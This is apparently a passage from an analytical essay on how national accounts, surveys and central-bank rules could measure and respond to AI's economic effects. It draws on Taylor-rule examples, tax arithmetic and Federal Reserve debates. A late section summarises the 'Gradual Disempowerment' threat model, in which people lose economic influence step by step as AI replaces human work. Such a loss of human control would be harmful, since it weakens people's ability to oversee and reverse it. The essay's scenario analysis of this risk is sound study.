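Surveys are the easiest to expand. Goldschlag proposes that the Census Bureau ask about AI every year in its Annual Business Survey, which has so far included such questions only in some years. He would also ask employers how many people they had hired or laid off because of AI. He expects these answers to become less accurate over time, because a company that has reorganised itself around AI can't easily say which changes AI caused.

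Estimates of AI use also depend on how the question is worded. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking companies whether they used AI "in the production of goods and services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The share answering yes rose from 10 to 17 percent. Goldschlag found estimates for 2025 ranging from 9 to 78 percent, depending on who was asked and what counted as AI. Even a correct percentage of companies can mislead, because large companies adopt first. Brookings cites a finding that fewer than 6 percent of American companies regularly used AI in 2018, but weighting companies by their number of employees raised the figure to 18 percent.

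A question about how much companies spend on AI would be more useful for the accounts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* asked the Census Bureau to add AI spending to that survey, which collects data on companies' finances. According to Goldschlag, the 2025 round is due to include such a question for many industries. The answers could directly fill in the "use" side of an AI account, but they will be slow to arrive, since by mid-2026 the bureau had published only the results for 2023.

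Brookings' index would be much faster. AI companies already meter the tokens their customers use. They would convert those counts into a common unit, add them up by industry and region, and report the totals without identifying anyone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would set the rules for counting.

But tokens are a poor unit of output. Models' answers to test questions have more than doubled in length each year, so an index based on tokens could double while people asked the same number of questions. Many customers also reach a model through another company's software, so the AI company may see only the software company. If a business downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, no AI company meters that use. Goldschlag also doubts that AI companies know enough about their customers to assign them to industries. The index would probably work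 best as an early sign that use is rising somewhere, which slower surveys could then investigate.

Statistics on tasks would show changes within a job that employment figures miss. If a paralegal spent 25 hours a week drafting and 10 checking, and now spends 10 drafting and 25 checking, labour statistics show the same person in the same job for the same hours. Brookings suggests adding questions about AI to the time-use diaries that Americans already fill in for the government, to record how long tasks take with and without it. Outcomes are harder to attribute to AI. An insurer may settle claims faster because of AI or because there were fewer storms that year.

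The capacity estimate doesn't require AI companies' cooperation, but it can't show who uses the computing. It also relies on two guesses about things only the companies know. One is how computing is split between training and serving customers. The other is that profit margins have stayed roughly the same, which matters because Korinek and McKelvey estimate what the computing costs and then deflate it with the prices customers pay. Suppose a company spends 50 on computing to provide services that it sells for 100. The next year it provides the same services at the same cost, but competition forces it to charge 60. The price has fallen by 40 percent, so measured output rises by 67 percent, to 50 / 0.6 = 83, even though actual output hasn't changed.

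### Getting data from AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily publish analyses of what people do with their chatbots, but Goldschlag points out that a company can stop publishing whenever doing so no longer benefits it. One company's customers also don't represent the whole economy. Ramp, which manages business expenses, found that 48 percent of its customers were paying for AI in February 2026. The Census Bureau's figure for all businesses that month was 18 percent.

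Statistical agencies could legally require more data than they now ask for. American companies have to answer the Census Bureau's main annual surveys, so adding a question on AI sales or computing costs would need official approval but probably no new law. A continuous feed of token counts is less like what surveys normally collect, so it would probably require an agreement or new legislation. In Britain, the Digital Economy Act of 2017 lets ONS require companies to give it data they already have. ONS would find it harder to use that power on records that an American company keeps in the United States.

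Goldschlag would prefer that AI companies agree to share lists of their business customers with the statistical agencies. The agencies would match the lists to their own confidential records, as they already do with patents. They could then see whether companies that buy AI hire fewer people, without relying on the AI companies' description of their customers.

Figures from AI companies need checking because the companies have a stake in them. A lab raising money benefits from looking large, and a lab facing complaints about job losses benefits from data showing that people use AI as a helper rather than a replacement. Honest companies can also count the same sale differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider 100 for a lab's model and the provider passes on 80, the lab may report revenue of 100 or 80, and adding the two companies' sales would give 200 or 180.

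Every sale is also someone's purchase, so statisticians can check AI companies' reported sales against what their customers report buying. If AI companies reported $60 billion of sales to American businesses and those businesses reported buying $45 billion, statisticians would know to look for resellers, foreign customers or purchases that companies had classed as ordinary software. They could also compare the figures with estimates of electricity use and chip sales.

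Agencies may still be unable to publish everything they collect. If two companies supply most of a market, each can subtract its own sales from the published total and learn roughly what the other sold. The Census Bureau already withholds about 28 percent of the state-level figures in its fortnightly business survey to protect confidentiality, and that survey covers far more companies than there are AI labs.

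### Falling response and political pressure

The fortnightly survey is the most up-to-date official source on AI use in the United States. The Census Bureau sends it to about 200,000 businesses at a time, and only 10 to 15 percent reply. That still gives at least 20,000 answers, so the random error is small, but the bias may be large. If 10 percent of businesses use AI, and 20 percent of those reply compared with 10 percent of the others, the overall response rate is 11 percent and AI users send 18 percent of the replies. The bureau can adjust for the size and industry of the businesses that reply, but not for their enthusiasm for AI.

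The response rate for Britain's labour force survey had fallen to about 17 percent by 2023, and that October the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended its usual employment figures. It brought them back in early 2024 with a warning about their quality and has been developing a replacement survey. The Tony Blair Institute's *Building a future ready evidence base in the UK* notes that response rates have fallen across advanced economies since the pandemic. It calls for more investment and legal support for ONS, and for treating statistics as national infrastructure.

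On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), hours after the bureau had lowered its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump said the figures were rigged but gave no evidence. Such revisions happen largely because some employers respond late to the bureau's survey, so they can get bigger as response rates fall. Estimates of how many jobs AI has eliminated would be at least as contentious, and future commissioners will know that McEntarfer was dismissed after publishing unwelcome figures.

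Two months later, a government shutdown stopped most federal data collection from 1 October to 12 November. BLS interviewed no households about their work in October, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month. BLS also couldn't go back and collect October's prices. Because it compares many rents with those of six months earlier, the gap affected its housing figures until the spring of 2026.

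Ron Jarmin of the US Census Bureau is more optimistic. In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (2026), he argues that the agencies are "in much better shape than in 1999", when they were struggling to measure computers and online shopping. They have since built databases that link companies to their workers over time. The fortnightly survey grew out of one that the bureau set up quickly during the pandemic. Jarmin is right that the tools have improved, but better databases don't get more businesses to reply to surveys.

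### Slow rules and fast technology

Official rules change slowly even when statisticians broadly agree on what to do. Statisticians drafting the 1993 SNA considered counting research and development as investment but decided against it. BEA published a satellite account for it in 1994 but added it to GDP only in 2013. Price indexes can lag too. Korinek and McKelvey cite the economist Jerry Hausman's estimate that leaving out mobile phones made official telephone inflation about 2.3 percentage points a year too high. BLS added them in 1998, some 15 years after they went on sale.

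Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing rose almost sixfold between 2023 and 2025. The Annual Business Survey's figures on AI are about two years old when they come out, and a spending figure with the same delay would have shown only about a sixth of the 2025 amount. Korinek and McKelvey therefore want agencies to start building AI accounts now, while the sector is small.

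A statistical agency can build a satellite account faster than the SNA can be revised, because a satellite account needs no international agreement. BEA's economists published their outline in January 2025, and Arora promised the first estimates for 2026. Regular production takes longer. Highfill and colleagues say a new account often takes years, because statisticians have to consult experts on what to include, find and check the data, and prepare the figures. The money usually has to come from Congress or another agency. Agencies also have to fit measuring AI in with other work. ONS planned to wait until December 2025 to begin scoping how to measure the depletion of natural resources, another part of the 2025 SNA, and expects the work to take several years.

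The industry codes will take longest to change. The United States, Canada and Mexico revise their shared classification every five years, and the next edition is due in 2027. If AI doesn't get its own category in that edition, the next regular opportunity will be in 2032.

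## Would poorer measurement weaken human control of the economy?

Korinek and McKelvey argue that it could, if measurement errors that hardly affect GDP today grow along with the AI industry.

They start with government budgets, which in rich countries rely heavily on taxes on income and payrolls. Part of this revenue disappears if AI takes over work that people used to do for pay. They argue that a finance ministry projecting revenue ten years ahead from conventional data would give this possibility too little weight, and so would have no replacement ready, such as a tax on computing or a public investment fund that shares the profits.

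Central banks could also make mistakes, because they infer the output gap and the natural rate of interest (the rate after inflation that keeps an economy on target) from accounts that barely show AI. Building AI uses up capital, electricity and skilled labour, which probably raises the natural rate. Korinek and McKelvey expect conventional statistics to show this late and faintly.

They also warn that the change could be abrupt. Suppose AI spending is 1 percent of GDP, and AI output triples each year while its price falls by two-thirds, so spending stays at 1 percent. If the price stops falling once customers compare it with wages, but output keeps tripling, spending reaches 3 percent of the original GDP after one year and 9 percent after two. A central bank accustomed to slow growth and low inflation would have little time to adjust.

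### What a 0.3 percent error does to interest rates

Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's missing profit implies that measured GDP falls short by about another 0.3 percent each year. We can put an error of that size through the Taylor rule, using the earlier example in which inflation is 3 percent and output is 2 percent below potential:

| | As recorded | Missing output added to actual GDP only | Missing output added to actual and potential GDP |
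|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 98.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Potential output | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.3 |
| Output gap | −2.0% | −1.7% | −2.0% |
| Interest rate | 4.50% | 4.65% | 4.50% |

If the missing output belongs only in actual GDP, the interest rate is wrong by 0.15 percentage points, less than the quarter point by which the Fed usually moves. If it also belongs in potential GDP, the rate doesn't change. The second case better describes Nvidia's profit. The economy was able to produce that value, so potential GDP was higher too. Economists also estimate potential GDP largely from past GDP, so anything missing from one is usually missing from the other.

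Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, mentioned a revision of about this size to American GDP for the first half of 2026. The Fed left its interest rate unchanged that day and mainly discussed inflation.

An error in the price index can do more harm, because the Taylor rule raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation. Suppose households spend 0.1 percent of their budgets on AI services, their true price falls by 94 percent in a year, and statisticians record no change. Measured inflation is then 0.09 points too high and the interest rate 0.14 points too high. If households spent 1 percent, the interest rate would be 1.4 points too high. The true fall in price is probably smaller for most customers, but better measurement of consumer AI prices could matter to a central bank fairly soon.

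### The errors that would matter more

Misjudging the trend in productivity is much more dangerous. Suppose the economy's potential and actual output both grow by 3 percent a year, but officials think potential grows by only 2 percent. Each year they believe output has risen another point above potential, although it is exactly at potential. After three years, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate 1.5 points too high.

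The opposite mistake is to believe the economy can sustain 3 percent growth when it can sustain only 2. After three years of 2 percent growth, officials think output is 3 percent below potential. If the error stays at that size, inflation settles at 5 percent instead of 2, by the same calculation Orphanides applied to the 1970s.

Missing a change in the natural rate has a similar effect. The Taylor rule assumes that the natural rate is 2 percent. If AI investment raises it to 3 percent and nobody adjusts the rule, inflation settles where

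p + 3 = p + 2 + 0.5(p − 2)

which gives p = 4 percent.

A productivity boom would probably cause both errors at once. The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said in November that permanently faster productivity growth may make firms want to invest and borrow more, which would raise interest rates, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. Suppose a boom adds one point to both growth and the natural rate, and officials notice neither:

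| Years into the boom | Error from the output gap | Error from the natural rate | Total error in the interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | +1.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

The interest rate is too low at first and too high later. In practice, officials would start to notice from inflation that something was wrong, but they might draw the wrong conclusion in the first year.

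An AI satellite account would help only a little with this, because a new trend takes time to show up even in perfect GDP figures. Korinek and McKelvey, in worrying about the natural rate, also overlook the bond market, which reacts quickly. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee September 15–16, 2026* (2026) report that yields on government bonds of two to ten years had risen by around 0.35 percentage points since the previous meeting. Market commentary attributed the rise partly to heavy borrowing for AI infrastructure, but also to geopolitics and stronger economic data, so the bond market shows that rates are rising but not how much of the rise is due to AI.

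### What happens to tax revenue

This year's tax revenue depends heavily on how income is split between wages and profits. Because a treasury collects taxes in current dollars, its revenue this year is the same whether statisticians estimate that AI output grew by 50 percent or 2,000 percent.

In a hypothetical economy with a GDP of 100, the government taxes wages of 60 at 25 percent and capital income of 40 at 15 percent, so revenue is 15 + 6 = 21. If wages fall to 50 and capital income rises to 50, revenue falls to 12.5 + 7.5 = 20. The government has lost revenue equal to 1 percent of GDP, and GDP would have to grow by an extra 5 percent to make up for it.

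In the American economy, 1 percent of GDP is about $300 billion a year. Korinek and McKelvey put AI GDP at $251 billion in 2025, so at that size, even taking everything the AI industry earned wouldn't cover the shortfall. Most of the new profit would have to come from companies that use AI, and they already report their profits to tax offices. Better AI statistics would help governments design a tax on computing, but a tax on profits may be more useful.

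The ministry would also notice the change soon after it began, because employers pay payroll taxes throughout the year and GDI records wages every quarter, but it lacks a forecast. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates of computing capacity could give some warning, since companies have to build data centres before AI can do much work. But capacity doesn't show how many jobs AI will replace. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* points out that forecasts range from modest gains to explosive growth, and that each budget is an implicit bet on one of them. Economists could disagree this widely even if they agreed on every current statistic.

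### Warsh's bet

Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, has argued for acting before the statistics show an AI boom. In an opinion piece quoted in MNI's *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates*, he predicted that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force". If companies can produce more with the same staff, the economy can grow faster without raising inflation, and the Fed can set lower interest rates. Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* reports that he thinks the growth may not appear in productivity statistics for some time, so policymakers are "going to have to make a bet".

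His precedent is Greenspan, who correctly suspected in 1996 that the official productivity figures were too low. CSIS's *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race* supports the comparison and warns that the Fed could stifle a productivity revolution. It argues that official statistics record AI investment as higher input costs. The accounts do treat spending on retraining staff and reorganising a business around AI this way, but they count chips and data centres as investment.

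Several of Warsh's colleagues read the 1990s differently. According to Fortune (2026), Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee objected that Greenspan used faster productivity growth as a reason to hold off raising rates, not to cut them. MNI adds that inflation was below 2 percent at the time. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) also notes that investors and executives now take a productivity surge for granted much more than they did then. People who expect to be richer may start spending before the extra goods exist.

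InvestmentNews' *Fed’s Barr signals patience on rates, warns AI boom could be inflationary* reports that Fed governor Michael Barr considered the AI boom "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". He thought AI could raise the natural rate in the long run and energy prices in the short run.

By the summer, inflation had made rate cuts hard to defend. In his August speech *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) put inflation at 3.7 percent over the preceding 12 months and said that the Fed's "predominant focus right now should be on prices". He also said that officials observe only activity and have to infer supply, and that economists don't understand the economy well enough to rely on a formula like the Taylor rule. The Fed raised its rate in September and held it at 3.75 to 4 percent in October.

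The Taylor rule shows how much hidden capacity officials would have to assume to justify an interest rate of 3.9 percent. With inflation at 3.7 percent and no output gap, the rule gives a rate of 3.7 + 0.85 + 2 = 6.55 percent. For it to give 3.9 percent, output would have to be more than 5 percent below potential. Officials have other reasons to stay below the rule, since part of this inflation comes from oil prices, which may fall again. But missing AI output can't account for that much slack, because adding even Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound for it would mostly raise actual and potential output together.

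The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee June 16–17, 2026* (2026) report that some members expected AI to lower costs eventually, while most thought that growth above potential, partly due to AI investment, could make inflation more persistent. The evidence so far from Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board supports the more cautious view. They find small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs, and they think the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI. However, the effect on prices of technology goods has been large enough to raise headline inflation.

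None of this disproves Warsh's longer-run view, and Carollo and colleagues also expect large productivity effects eventually. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, describes Warsh's view as a long-run bet at a time when AI is adding to inflation. That seems right, because a central bank that cut rates now in anticipation of productivity gains that arrive in 2029 would have three years of extra inflation first.

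Warsh has set up five task forces, one on the Fed's data sources and another on productivity and jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026). He spoke more about AI's risks in November than in earlier speeches, Rugaber reports, but did not mention inflation. The committee next meets on 8 and 9 December.

### What officials can learn from other figures

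The Fed looks at more than GDP. In his August speech, Warsh cited unemployment claims, credit conditions, company profits and the prices of 199 kinds of consumer goods and services. If GDP misses some of what AI produces, these figures may still show whether the economy is overheating, although automation would distort some of them too.

Inflation is the most useful check, because it reflects the balance between spending and supply whether people or machines do the producing. If AI has created capacity that nobody recorded, inflation should keep coming in below forecast. For now, AI is mostly pushing prices up. Data centres compete with phone and computer makers for chips, and in October smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record. Officials then have to decide whether this is general inflation or a shortage of memory chips.

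The unemployment rate could become a poor guide for policymakers. If 96 people have jobs and 4 are looking for one, the rate is 4.0 percent. If AI then replaces three of the workers and they give up looking for work, 4 people out of 97 are unemployed, and the rate rises only to 4.1 percent. The economics blog Money and Banking reports that economists expect unemployment to differ little between slow and rapid AI progress, so the Fed won't be able to use it to tell which is happening until long after it has to decide. The link between jobs and output would also weaken. Full employment normally means that an economy has little spare capacity, but it wouldn't mean that if idle data centres could do the extra work.

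Tax receipts arrive quickly and are hard to dispute. But in the example above, a shift from wages to profits reduced revenue from 21 to 20 while output stayed the same. An official who judged the economy by tax receipts would mistake this shift for a mild recession.

Electricity use would become the most distorted indicator. Economists have long used it as a rough check on industrial activity, but in a country where data centres take a growing share of power, total use can rise while ordinary factories close. Statisticians can correct for this by reporting data centres separately.

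A central bank that uses these figures together is unlikely to go years without noticing a large AI boom or slump. The figures are less helpful in the first months, when they conflict.

### Growth without bargaining power

Good measurement might not be enough to keep people in control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the economy step by step, without any AI system seizing power.

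They argue that economies serve people because companies and governments depend on them. Companies need workers, so they have to pay them. Those workers are also the customers, so companies make what they want to buy. Governments need people's taxes and labour, so they have reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for nearly all human work, each of these needs weakens. A company or country that keeps using people risks losing out to competitors that don't. As wages shrink, people have less influence through spending, striking and paying taxes, which makes it harder for them to reverse the change.

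The national accounts could record this perfectly:

| | Today | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 160 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 20% |

In one scenario, GDP grows by 7.2 percent a year, a rate any government would welcome, while wages fall by a third. Both changes are measured accurately. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a Washington workshop where participants discussed a less extreme scenario, an imaginary 2030 in which economic growth has nearly doubled but underemployment has risen from 8 to 14 percent.

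How realistic this is depends first on whether AI can replace nearly all work. Earlier technologies created new jobs as they removed old ones. According to FedScoop, Warsh told members of Congress that there would be more labour and higher wages "if this follows prior trends". Current evidence of small effects on jobs doesn't settle the matter, because the argument is about AI that is much better at working alone than today's systems.

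The answer also depends on who owns capital. People who own shares, directly or through a pension or public fund, receive income without working. With the figures in the table, a government could tax capital income at 40 percent and hand out 64, more than today's wages. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that this depends on voters keeping the power to demand it from a state that no longer needs their work. Oil states are a partial comparison. Norway put its oil revenue into a public fund and remained a democracy, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Several governments with large oil revenues and weaker institutions have used the money to avoid answering to their citizens.

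### What labour's share shows so far

Labour's share of output began falling long before generative AI. In American businesses outside farming, it was above 60 percent at the start of the century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics initially estimated it at 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. AI may have contributed recently, but it can't explain most of the fall.

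Part of the decline also comes from accounting. In the earlier example of the delivery firm, counting a program as an investment raised GDP from 500 to 550. If total wages in that economy are 300, labour's share drops from 60 to 54.5 percent, even though no one's pay has changed. This effect grows as companies invest more in software and AI models.

A falling labour share doesn't have to mean falling pay, either. If GDP rises from 100 to 150 and labour's share falls from 60 to 50 percent, wages still rise from 60 to 75. But recent American pay has risen more slowly than prices. According to the June minutes, average hourly earnings rose by 3.4 percent in the year to May, while Fed staff estimated that consumer prices rose by 4.1 percent. The minutes attribute the price rises to tariffs and energy prices as well as AI demand, so these figures aren't evidence that AI is replacing workers. They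 do show that pay can fall behind prices while GDP grows and unemployment stays low, and that ordinary statistics can detect this.

Labour's share may still be a better early sign than unemployment. In the economists' forecasts in Money and Banking, it falls several percentage points further by 2030 with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. Statisticians already calculate it, so governments could watch it without waiting for AI accounts.

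### When officials can see but can't act

The Fed's present difficulty is mostly a lack of tools rather than poor measurement. Its October minutes record that many participants saw AI demand straining supply and raising prices (quoted in Lichtenberg, *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers*, 2026). But companies building data centres barely respond to interest rates, and Paul Donovan, an economist at UBS, called AI demand "largely beyond the Fed's reach". To offset it, the Fed would have to push rate-sensitive parts of the economy close to recession, including home buyers, people with car loans and small businesses. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that lower housing investment is already offsetting the effect of data centres on interest rates.

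A more accurate estimate of AI investment wouldn't help the Fed slow that investment without hurting home buyers. This is Tinbergen's point about needing enough independent instruments. Other public bodies have more direct means, such as planning permission, electricity prices and taxes. Voters can also oppose a local data centre without consulting national accounts. In November they approved measures restricting data centres in 44 places, according to a count that Lichtenberg cites.

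A government can also choose the wrong target, and better data can make that problem worse. If it judges itself by GDP, it would see the ten-year table above as a success, and a more complete measure of AI output would make the success look bigger. Kulveit and colleagues do want more measurement, but of how much influence people retain. According to Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, the economist Michael Spence fears that AI's transformation of the economy may barely show up in statistics yet could widen wealth inequality. In that case, a government would need figures on who owns what more urgently than a better measure of GDP.

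### Hayek's objection

The argument so far has assumed that it is good for governments to see more. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that an economy runs largely on knowledge of particular places and moments, such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessel is about to sail half empty. Hayek wrote that this kind of knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", because statisticians have to add unlike things together and so discard the details that matter.

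Prices let people act on such knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere economise on it without knowing why. Today, when data centres buy up the supply of memory chips, a phone maker sees the higher price and puts less memory in its cheaper models. No ministry has to know how many chips each company needs. An official who treated the higher price purely as inflation to suppress would work against a useful signal.

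In August, Warsh described a related "hall-of-mirrors problem", in which investors watch the Fed for clues, the Fed watches market prices, and both can miss what is happening in the economy. A central bank learns less from prices when traders set them by guessing what the bank will do.

Hayek's argument is very strong against a government that tries to direct production, and weaker against one that sets a single interest rate or a tax. Those decisions apply to the whole economy, so someone has to estimate totals, however crudely. Market prices also give no warning of the scenario that worries Kulveit and colleagues, because falling wages are the correct price signal if companies stop needing workers.

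James Scott worried less about ignorance than about what a powerful state does with a simplified picture. If a ministry rewarded industries for using more tokens, token use would soon rise, whether or not anyone read the output. A detailed record of which companies and people use AI, and for what, could also help a government favour its friends or watch its critics. An AI satellite account carries little of this risk because it publishes only totals that don't identify anyone. A continuous feed of data from AI companies carries more, so it matters who may see the records and whether the law limits them to statistical use. The risk is greater in the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where a state could need its citizens less while knowing more and more about them.
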